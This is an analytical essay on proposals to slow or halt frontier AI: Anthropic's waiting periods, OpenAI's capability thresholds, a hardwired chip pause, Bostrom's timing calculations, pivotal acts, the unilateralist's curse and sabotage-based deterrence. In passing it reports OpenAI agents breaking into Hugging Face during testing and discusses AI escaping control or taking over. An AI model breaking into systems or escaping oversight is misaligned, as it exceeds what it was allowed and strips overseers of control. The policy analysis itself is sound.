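There may not be much time for that. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is well short of the sixfold increase in the example, and it does not show when people would lose track of the research.

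### From a six-month pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. They asked all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4". None of the leading laboratories did. Inc. Russia reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter omitted most technical detail and did not explain where a pause was needed.

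Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. The models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Later campaigners dropped the fixed period. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Since nobody can calculate how much computing power is too much, they suggested setting the limit very low, with an international authority monitoring anyone who has more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

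That October the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Unlike a six-month pause, which would have ended regardless of what anyone had learned by then, the ban could last forever if scientists never agreed.

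The next large appeal was much milder and came from employees of leading AI companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 people signed it. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean influencing when AI above a given level of capability appears. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

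In 2023 the campaigners set the limit at a model that already existed. In 2026 the employees were worried about automated AI research, which had partly begun, but they asked only for the means to act later. The heads of the companies had also changed their positions. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) describes Altman telling staff in September that OpenAI might slow down, possibly together with other laboratories. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he soon explained that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the open letter, had already suggested a limit on how much AI capabilities could grow each year.

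### How much time Anthropic's waits would buy

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by six weeks, from November to January. He also announced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, during which the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. He proposed a law that would require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for every leading company, and an agency could make it much longer.

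Amodei wants the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks is not yet possible but may be soon.

A fixed wait before each generation of AI can work on its successor slows fast research much more than slow research. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it about 8 percent longer. If AI researchers cut a generation to two weeks, a 14-day wait doubles it, and a 90-day wait makes it more than seven times as long. With a 90-day wait, a company could use at most about four new generations a year for this work, however clever its AI became. But the wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and the previous model can keep working in the meantime.

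The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of Anthropic's 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's power to stop it, a number he considers optimistic. Six waits would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The legal wait might therefore add roughly the time Amodei thinks useful, but Anthropic's own wait would add far less.

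Häggström had compared Amodei's original plan to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50. He argued that the only safe thing to do is stop. After reading the November figures, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. A driver who takes a second to react and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 70 metres to stop from 90, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who could see 30 metres ahead could therefore stop in time at 50 but not at 85. In Häggström's fog, the driver can hardly see a hand in front of the windscreen, so no speed is safe.

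Amodei disagrees with him mainly about how far ahead researchers can see. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and expects researchers to see further if they have more time to study them. AI development would then differ from driving in fog, where slowing down doesn't improve visibility. But the extra time helps only if the dangers of the next models resemble those of present ones. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who objects that nothing in the plan would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

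Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's own account of its delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic's share offering prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The outside evaluators it has begun to admit could check those decisions if they see enough of the company's daily work.

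### Limits on intelligence, a ban and a halt in hardware

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) sets out the proposal's two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, with a limit that could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it.

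OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Models have long been better than people at this, so perplexity can rank models but can't show how far one surpasses people at other skills, such as persuasion or planning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Its only firm suggestion was that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

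The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September is much stricter. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in force. The pause deals with a problem for the ban, which is that regulators cannot test a system until someone has built it, and by then it may be too late. But Congress could end the pause within months by passing weak rules, or leave it in place for years by failing to agree on any. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers.

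The most detailed plan for a long halt is the "hardwired" pause, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only do inference, which means running a model that already exists. People could therefore go on using existing AI. Two of the researchers, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the United States and China would both have to want the halt, but wouldn't have to trust each other. Fithian says that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months, which would be very hard to pass off as other work.

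Few companies can make advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets the mirrors for them from one German firm. *AI breakout time* adds that inspectors can trace a $400 million machine much more easily than a $40,000 purchase.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inference-only chips would take one to four years to arrive, and warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. If the window closes in a year, the halt would at first depend entirely on inspectors finding and watching the training chips that already exist. Fithian concedes that the tools for doing this are still under development.

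Whether the halt could last ten years depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If training a model as good as Astra takes 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two thirds every year, it would take about 400 chips after five years and only two after ten. If the number fell by a third every year, it would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, accept that the length of the pause depends on this rate. A halt would itself slow these efficiency gains, because researchers need large experiments to find them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime that would cap the computing power used in training. It would also restrict research into more capable AI and into training spread over many sites, so officials would have to police research as well as hardware.

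| Proposal | Where the danger begins | Time it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Not specified | At least six weeks, once, at one company |
| Anthropic's own wait | AI that builds its successors without people | 14 days per generation at one company |
| Amodei's proposed law | AI that builds its successors without people | 60 to 90 days per generation, or longer if an agency decides |
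| OpenAI's thresholds | First where people can't monitor models, later where AI is too far beyond them | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that surpasses human intellect | A pause until federal rules are in force, then a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Hardwired pause | Somewhere beyond today's models | About ten years, if the United States and China agree |

Amodei's and OpenAI's approaches depend on someone recognising the dangerous level as AI nears it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can, because scientists do not know how to reliably predict the dangers a model will pose. Halting all frontier training avoids this difficulty, but it also stops models that would have been harmless.

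### Stopping too early

A government that pauses AI development before there is much to learn may have no support for another pause when it matters. Suppose voters will tolerate only a one-year pause, and researchers would learn twice as much from a year with next year's models as from a year with today's. Waiting is then better if the chance of the window closing first is below 50 percent. The case for saving the pause is weaker the more suddenly people expect the window to close.

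The 2023 letter evidently did not use up support for a slowdown, since several people who had rejected the letter were calling for one three years later. But nobody had paused, so nobody had lost a job or an investment to a pause. The public might be less patient after a real halt in which nothing happened.

Governments can reduce this risk by starting with rules they can easily change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, noted that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, while slow regulation could expose people to great danger. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often. An agency could similarly adjust the length of a waiting period each year, but it would be impractical to rebuild the world's chip factories that often.

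A pause on training can also make the next advance more sudden. If manufacturers keep making chips during a three-year halt and the available computing power doubles each year, the first new model could use eight times as much as the last, and researchers would have had no chance to study models in between. The hardwired pause avoids much of this by ending the production of training chips and gradually retiring the old ones. A shorter pause could end in stages, with a limit on computing power that rises a little every few months. Unpublished ideas would still accumulate, and inspectors could not count them as they do chips.

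### Who would carry on

Stopping one company or country may only hand the lead to someone less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly agree that they may need to slow down, but that none can risk doing so alone. They can still manage short halts. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

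Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so he wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against this position. If four companies are level and one stops, the other three may reach advanced AI almost as soon as they would have otherwise, so applying Häggström's principle requires an estimate of how much delay the company's example would cause. A company that shut down a profitable business out of fear would give governments unusually strong evidence that its warnings were sincere, but it would lose its influence over how the remaining companies worked.

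Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If he stopped believing it could be built safely, he writes, Anthropic would stop. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason seems to apply to a pause without China, and that America's lead is large enough for it to manage even that. He would like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or that it would notice in time if it couldn't.

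The third reason matters most to the argument about timing. Under Amodei's plan, people continue developing AI until they see that the danger is too great, so the plan works only if they see it while they can still stop. Supporters of an early halt doubt they will.

### A halt that never ends, or that suits the leaders

A ban that ends only when developers prove superintelligence is safe may last forever, because proving it may require building the system. An agency created to enforce the ban would also have an interest in continuing it. But scientific pauses have ended before. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California let most of this work resume under safety rules. The biologists could resume carefully because they could test the risks with weakened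 bacteria in secure laboratories, but nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence similarly safe to study.

A fixed end date helps, although developers also know when to be ready to race. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, in Mint, describes the hardwired proposal's suggestion that an international body could run "scientific preserves" where training-capable chips remained. Researchers there might learn enough to end the halt, but the preserves would also be the obvious place for a government to cheat or seize a lead.

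Other opponents suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But even sincere people can write rules that suit them. Altman has said that the main difficulty is slowing down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

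Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for suspicion than its essays do. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what Amodei now proposes. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to make strong legislation one of his priorities. Westover and Sheffield fear that his proposal would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

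The proposals differ in how much they would help the leading companies. A waiting period that applies only to models far ahead of the rest would slow the leaders and let others catch up. A ten-year halt would leave today's best models unsurpassed, which would benefit their owners unless governments controlled prices or required licensing. Under OpenAI's plan, the companies would agree among themselves on standards that later competitors would have to meet.

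### The people who would die waiting

A pause would itself cause deaths if it delayed cures. People with fatal illnesses may die long before any loss of control over AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If cures would prevent half of those deaths, delaying them by one year would mean that about 30 million people die who could have lived longer.

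Nick Bostrom made the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it gives people more years on average as long as

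(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be below about 97 percent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is not an argument against waiting until it is safer. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. In a simplified version of the problem, about 0.75 percent of people die during each year of delay. If launching today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of survivors is 80 in every 100 people. After a year's delay, 99.25 of those 100 would still be alive, so the risk would have to fall to about 19.4 percent to keep the expected number of survivors at 80. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

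If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, waiting that long easily passes this test. Waiting two years to cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent would raise the number of survivors in every 100 people from 80 to nearly 89. But if safety research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, from 20 to 19.8 percent, more people would die during the wait than it would save. Whether a person gains from waiting also depends on how likely they are to die soon. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year would need the risk to fall by about 9 percentage points, while a healthy child would gain from almost any reduction.

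Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a much longer delay, as he did in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for a longer life, but a company that builds superintelligence makes that choice for eight billion people. Many of them might prefer their 40 years to a 3 percent chance of 1,400, although the average number of years is almost the same. Bostrom does allow for people who value each extra year less than the one before, which makes them more cautious.

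Medicine may not need superintelligence either. AlphaFold, an AI system that can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. During a hardwired pause, researchers could keep using it and every other existing model to look for drugs. Testing those drugs on patients would still often take years, however capable the AI that designed them. A one-year halt on new models might therefore delay many cures by much less than a year, but a ten-year halt could cause far longer delays if the hardest diseases require much better AI.

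In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the system itself. But competition would also be fiercest then, and the laboratory would have to keep the system secure during the pause. A pause before release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were still being tested at the time.

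## Does a short window justify one actor forcing the outcome?

A pause fails if a single capable developer refuses to join it. Some people expect at least one to refuse, and conclude that the first project to build controllable AGI will have to stop all the others by itself. They call this a pivotal act, which is a single action, usually relying on advanced AI, that removes the danger from all other AI projects.

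### Why the first project would have little time

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Even if the most powerful developers all held back, weaker ones would get there later unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Building only a weak, harmless system would not help, because it could not stop a careless rival from building a dangerous one six months later. Yudkowsky also thought persuasion was too weak, and mocked the idea of having a language model post well-informed arguments on Twitter. He concluded that the first project must use its AI to stop everyone else while it still has few or no competitors.

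The history of language models supports his guess about how fast others follow. By the spring of 2025, two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all had models at least as good. If leads last longer once AI does most AI research, as defenders of racing expect, the first project will also have more time to try less drastic measures.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, because microscopic machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, and he thinks an AI that could direct them would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and he calls it a mild overestimate. He also says he chose an example he could honestly disown because every pivotal act he knew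 of was too extreme for public debate.

An AI that could stop every other project could also kill everyone if it did not do what its makers wanted, as Yudkowsky himself insists. He thinks that no system is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough for the task, and that its makers could not practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt. The project would have to align a very dangerous system on the first try, before its rivals caught up, and he thought nobody was on course to do that. In *AGI Ruin* the need for a pivotal act is mainly a reason for pessimism.

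His standard for an acceptable risk depends on that pessimism. He would settle for an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die can reasonably take that gamble, but for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, the remedy might be more dangerous than the threat.

### Why planning the act might make things worse

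Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that merely intending such an act does harm. By 2022 he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought an AI laboratory should forcibly shut down its rivals, and many more who joked about it ambiguously. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he argued that a laboratory with this plan would make others afraid that it might destroy the world by mistake, and that they would then hurry to carry out their own pivotal act first.

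A plan to destroy rivals' computers would count as an increase in enmity in the model of competing teams by Armstrong and colleagues, since losing to someone who will destroy your computers is worse than losing to someone who won't. A leader ahead by 0.3 in capability can maintain a safety level of 60 percent when enmity is 0.5, but only 40 percent when it is 0.75. A laboratory could try to keep its plan secret, but employees leave and talk about what they know.

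The plan would also damage the laboratory that adopted it. The laboratory would need staff willing to invade other people's property, and its managers would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the laboratory. As the team grew, new employees would question the plan and colleagues would trust each other less. If the team gained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, even if it had not finished checking that the AI was safe.

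Critch also argued that the case for a pivotal act leaves out the help a company could get from others. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But it doesn't follow that the first project must destroy the others' hardware. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people who doubted they were possible. Those people can then help to bring in regulation.

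Critch thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable computers in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to do it. He proposed instead a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. In his example, states and companies make the internet much more secure and install devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. They could do this gradually, and each could refuse to continue if it thought the project had become dangerous.

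In a comment on Critch's essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening any such scheme would be. His questions are fair, because a country that refuses monitoring faces coercion whether one laboratory or fifty governments demand it. But fifty governments are more likely than one laboratory to notice a mistake in time to correct it.

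### Could one project succeed where governments would not?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that frightening demonstrations would move governments to act. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Everybody understands why plagues are bad, and no large industry depends on these experiments, yet the world has not banned them. The United States stopped funding some of them between 2014 and 2017 and ordered another halt in 2025, but neither was a worldwide ban, and AI makes far more money than this research does.

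Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than aiming for one that the world's governments carried out together, even after allowing for how others would react. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so this can be true only if the governments have at most a 1 percent chance of success. Scott Alexander gives a 15 percent chance that talks would produce a good pause if the United States sought one. On that figure, the overall chance falls below 1 percent only if the United States has less than a 7 percent chance of seeking a pause. Wentworth's claim therefore depends on near-total pessimism about politics. He may be right to be that pessimistic, but he offered only one analogy in support.

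Carrying out the act might not make anyone safer either. One critic asked what the company would do after destroying the world's AI chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the factories. It would then need an AI that could defeat armies, or one that could persuade or replace governments. A defender conceded that destroying the existing chips would not be enough, and suggested microscopic machines that would keep destroying new ones. But the original plan was to use a limited AI that was easier to align, and each such addition requires a more capable one.

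Another defender preferred a less destructive example, in which AI would help build digital copies of the best human thinkers. Thousands of these copies, running very fast, would monitor other AGI projects and intervene only against dangerous ones. This might be less likely to start a war, but an AI that understood the brain well enough to copy it might be very general and hard to control. The same defender complained that critics used "safer" in two senses. A careful project that refuses to act is less likely to cause a disaster, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall because someone else may cause one. This is a good reason to compare the total risk of acting and of refusing to act, as long as the comparison includes how rivals would respond to the plan when they learn of it.

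Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies alignment, agreed that the original idea looked hostile and might provoke an attack on the project. But she thought the idea's critics assumed that AI would improve slowly and that many developers would stay roughly level. If one project suddenly pulled far ahead and no international project existed, the critics' alternatives might be unavailable. She therefore asked how such a project could behave as cooperatively as possible.

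Her main rule is that the project should commit not to make anyone predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey the law, except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. It would compensate economies it disrupted, and would use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for true conclusions. Rivals who believed these promises would have less to fear from this project than from one that planned to destroy their computers.

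Kosoy's plan requires an AI that can be trusted to interpret these commitments, which is more than Yudkowsky's example requires. When a commenter asked how a project would know that it was in a world where one actor could safely take control, she replied that the project only had to be sure that its AI was aligned. The evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory confirmed by experiments. No such theory exists yet, so a project that acted under time pressure today would lack that evidence.

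Alexander accepted that founding a company to commit a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but he thought a good team that unexpectedly found itself able to stop all other projects should perhaps do so. Such a team would have learned that AGI had arrived, that progress had been fast, and that regulation had not been enough to stop it. He thought a norm in favour of acting would not necessarily speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will do so whatever the norm is.

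The distinction is hard to maintain, because once laboratories expect the leader to use such an opportunity, each has more reason to try to be the leader. Alexander hoped that good teams would be equally happy to see any other good team succeed, but OpenAI's founders did not feel that way about Google. He was more worried that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He thought the team should make an ordinary comparison between the danger of acting now and the danger that someone else builds an unaligned AI while it waits, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in making it.

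### The most optimistic actor decides

Even if no team is biased, the group as a whole will act too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they make honest mistakes about whether the action would do good. A harmful action therefore happens as soon as one member wrongly thinks it would do good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few would do little harm.

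If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors judge independently and each has a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. So there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them mistakenly acts.

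| Actors able to act | Chance that someone acts, if each has a 10% chance of error | Chance that someone acts, if each has a 20% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

The idea of a unilateralist's curse comes from auctions, where the winner tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else thought the item was worth less than the winner paid. Similarly, a team that is about to shut down all its rivals should ask why nobody else who could do this has done it. The others may have been slower or more timid, or they may have noticed something wrong with the plan.

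Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act because, if ten projects can build AGI, it takes only one that wrongly believes its system is safe to cause a disaster. He wants the first careful project to prevent that. But the careful project must also judge whether its own system is safe, and if several projects consider themselves careful, the one that acts first will tend to be the one that most overestimates the safety of its system. A pivotal act therefore reduces the risk only if the project that carries it out is right about its own system.

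The figures hold only if mistakes are independent. Researchers at different laboratories read the same papers and use similar methods, so they make some of the same mistakes. This overlap lowers the chance of a harmful act, which would be 10 percent instead of 65 if all ten always erred together. But it also makes asking the others less protective, because they will tend to agree with the mistake.

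### Deciding without time to consult

A closing window makes the curse worse by taking away the easiest remedy, asking other people. If the ten actors acted only after a majority vote, a harmful action would pass about once in 7,000 times. Requiring even one of the other nine to agree would cut the chance of a harmful act from 65 to 26 percent, and requiring two would cut it to 7 percent. But an actor who thinks the window closes tonight may decide there is no time for even two conversations. Haste also makes each actor more likely to err. If it doubles each actor's chance of a mistake to 20 percent, the chance that someone acts rises from 65 to 89 percent.

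The unilateralist's curse also applies to estimates of how long the window will stay open. If the window closes in five years, and ten groups make independent estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years, the shortest estimate will typically be a little under two years. The group with that estimate will feel the greatest need to act without the others. A government or laboratory should therefore give less weight to its own deadline if it is much earlier than everyone else's, unless it has information that they lack.

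Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project, faced a decision of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues write that he realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's bomb project, although Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum persuaded the government in 1940, have a stronger claim. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. But if Germany had been close to a bomb, his silence could have been disastrous, so telling people in his position never to act isn't enough.

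Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the actors to share what they know before deciding, but this takes time, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. A second is for each actor to assume that everyone else has judged the action to be bad, and to go ahead only if it still seems good. In one version of their model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, if two people can each act alone, each should act only if the estimated benefit is at least about half as large as a typical error in estimating it. With four people, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as a typical error.

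The last remedy is to follow a rule about who decides, regardless of one's own view. The actors can defer to existing laws and institutions, or hold a vote. If they cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote among everyone able to act and go ahead only if a majority would approve. This takes a few minutes, so even someone with no time to consult the others has no excuse for ignoring what they would think. The actors can also agree in advance on who will decide in an emergency, which is much easier while there is still plenty of time.

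If only the laboratories that can build AGI get a vote, anyone who stopped working on it because they thought it too dangerous is excluded. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone an action affects might deserve a say, and a pivotal act would affect eight billion people.

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If ten governments must all approve a good treaty and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one blocks it. Supporters of a pivotal act can cite this as a reason not to wait for the whole world, but it is also a reason to design agreements that a large majority can start without the rest. Such agreements depart from unanimity much less than letting one laboratory decide.

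*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their advice. Many scientific and moral advances began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that conformity may once have been so strong that something had to offset it. Ellsberg's leak also left Congress, the courts and voters free to decide how to respond, whereas a pivotal act is meant to settle the matter irreversibly.

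### From laboratories to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has since focused on persuading governments to stop AI development. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt, and Futurism quotes his demand to "shut down all the large GPU clusters". He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2025 MIRI's governance researchers proposed that countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI projects everywhere, and then use it.

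MIRI's proposed halt is close to Critch's view that humanity as a whole, not a laboratory, should be able to shut AI down in an emergency, except that MIRI wants to do it before the emergency. It avoids the worst difficulty of the original idea, because governments can seize chips or bomb buildings without first building a superhuman AI and hoping that it obeys. But it needs the United States and China to agree, which Wentworth thought unlikely. The original idea attracted him because it didn't depend on such an agreement.

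### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that could not get such an agreement might threaten to attack instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting balance of threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every country. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that expects sabotage may not start one.

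States could begin by spying on an AI project, then have insiders or hackers quietly sabotage its training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each step would be preventive, because the project would not yet have attacked anyone. Sabotage differs from a pivotal act in that it does not require advanced AI, several states can threaten it, and it works best when the threat alone deters the project.

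Hendrycks and colleagues think the alternatives are worse. They doubt that rivals would trust a moratorium without good ways to check it, and they expect an open American attempt to monopolise superintelligence to provoke the attacks that Katzke and Futerman feared. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful question is how to keep it from leading to war.

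The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" alludes to Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Longterm Wiki lists critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who doubt that the comparison holds. They object that rivals may not see the project in time, that nobody has said clearly what would trigger an attack, and that an attack could escalate. Nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is still possible after an attack. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, so the threat of it no longer deters anyone after that.

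Detecting the project in time would probably require spies or access to the developer's computers, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever is being trained there. The protection against theft that Aschenbrenner wanted for American laboratories would also stop China from seeing whether it needed to attack, and China might then assume that it did.

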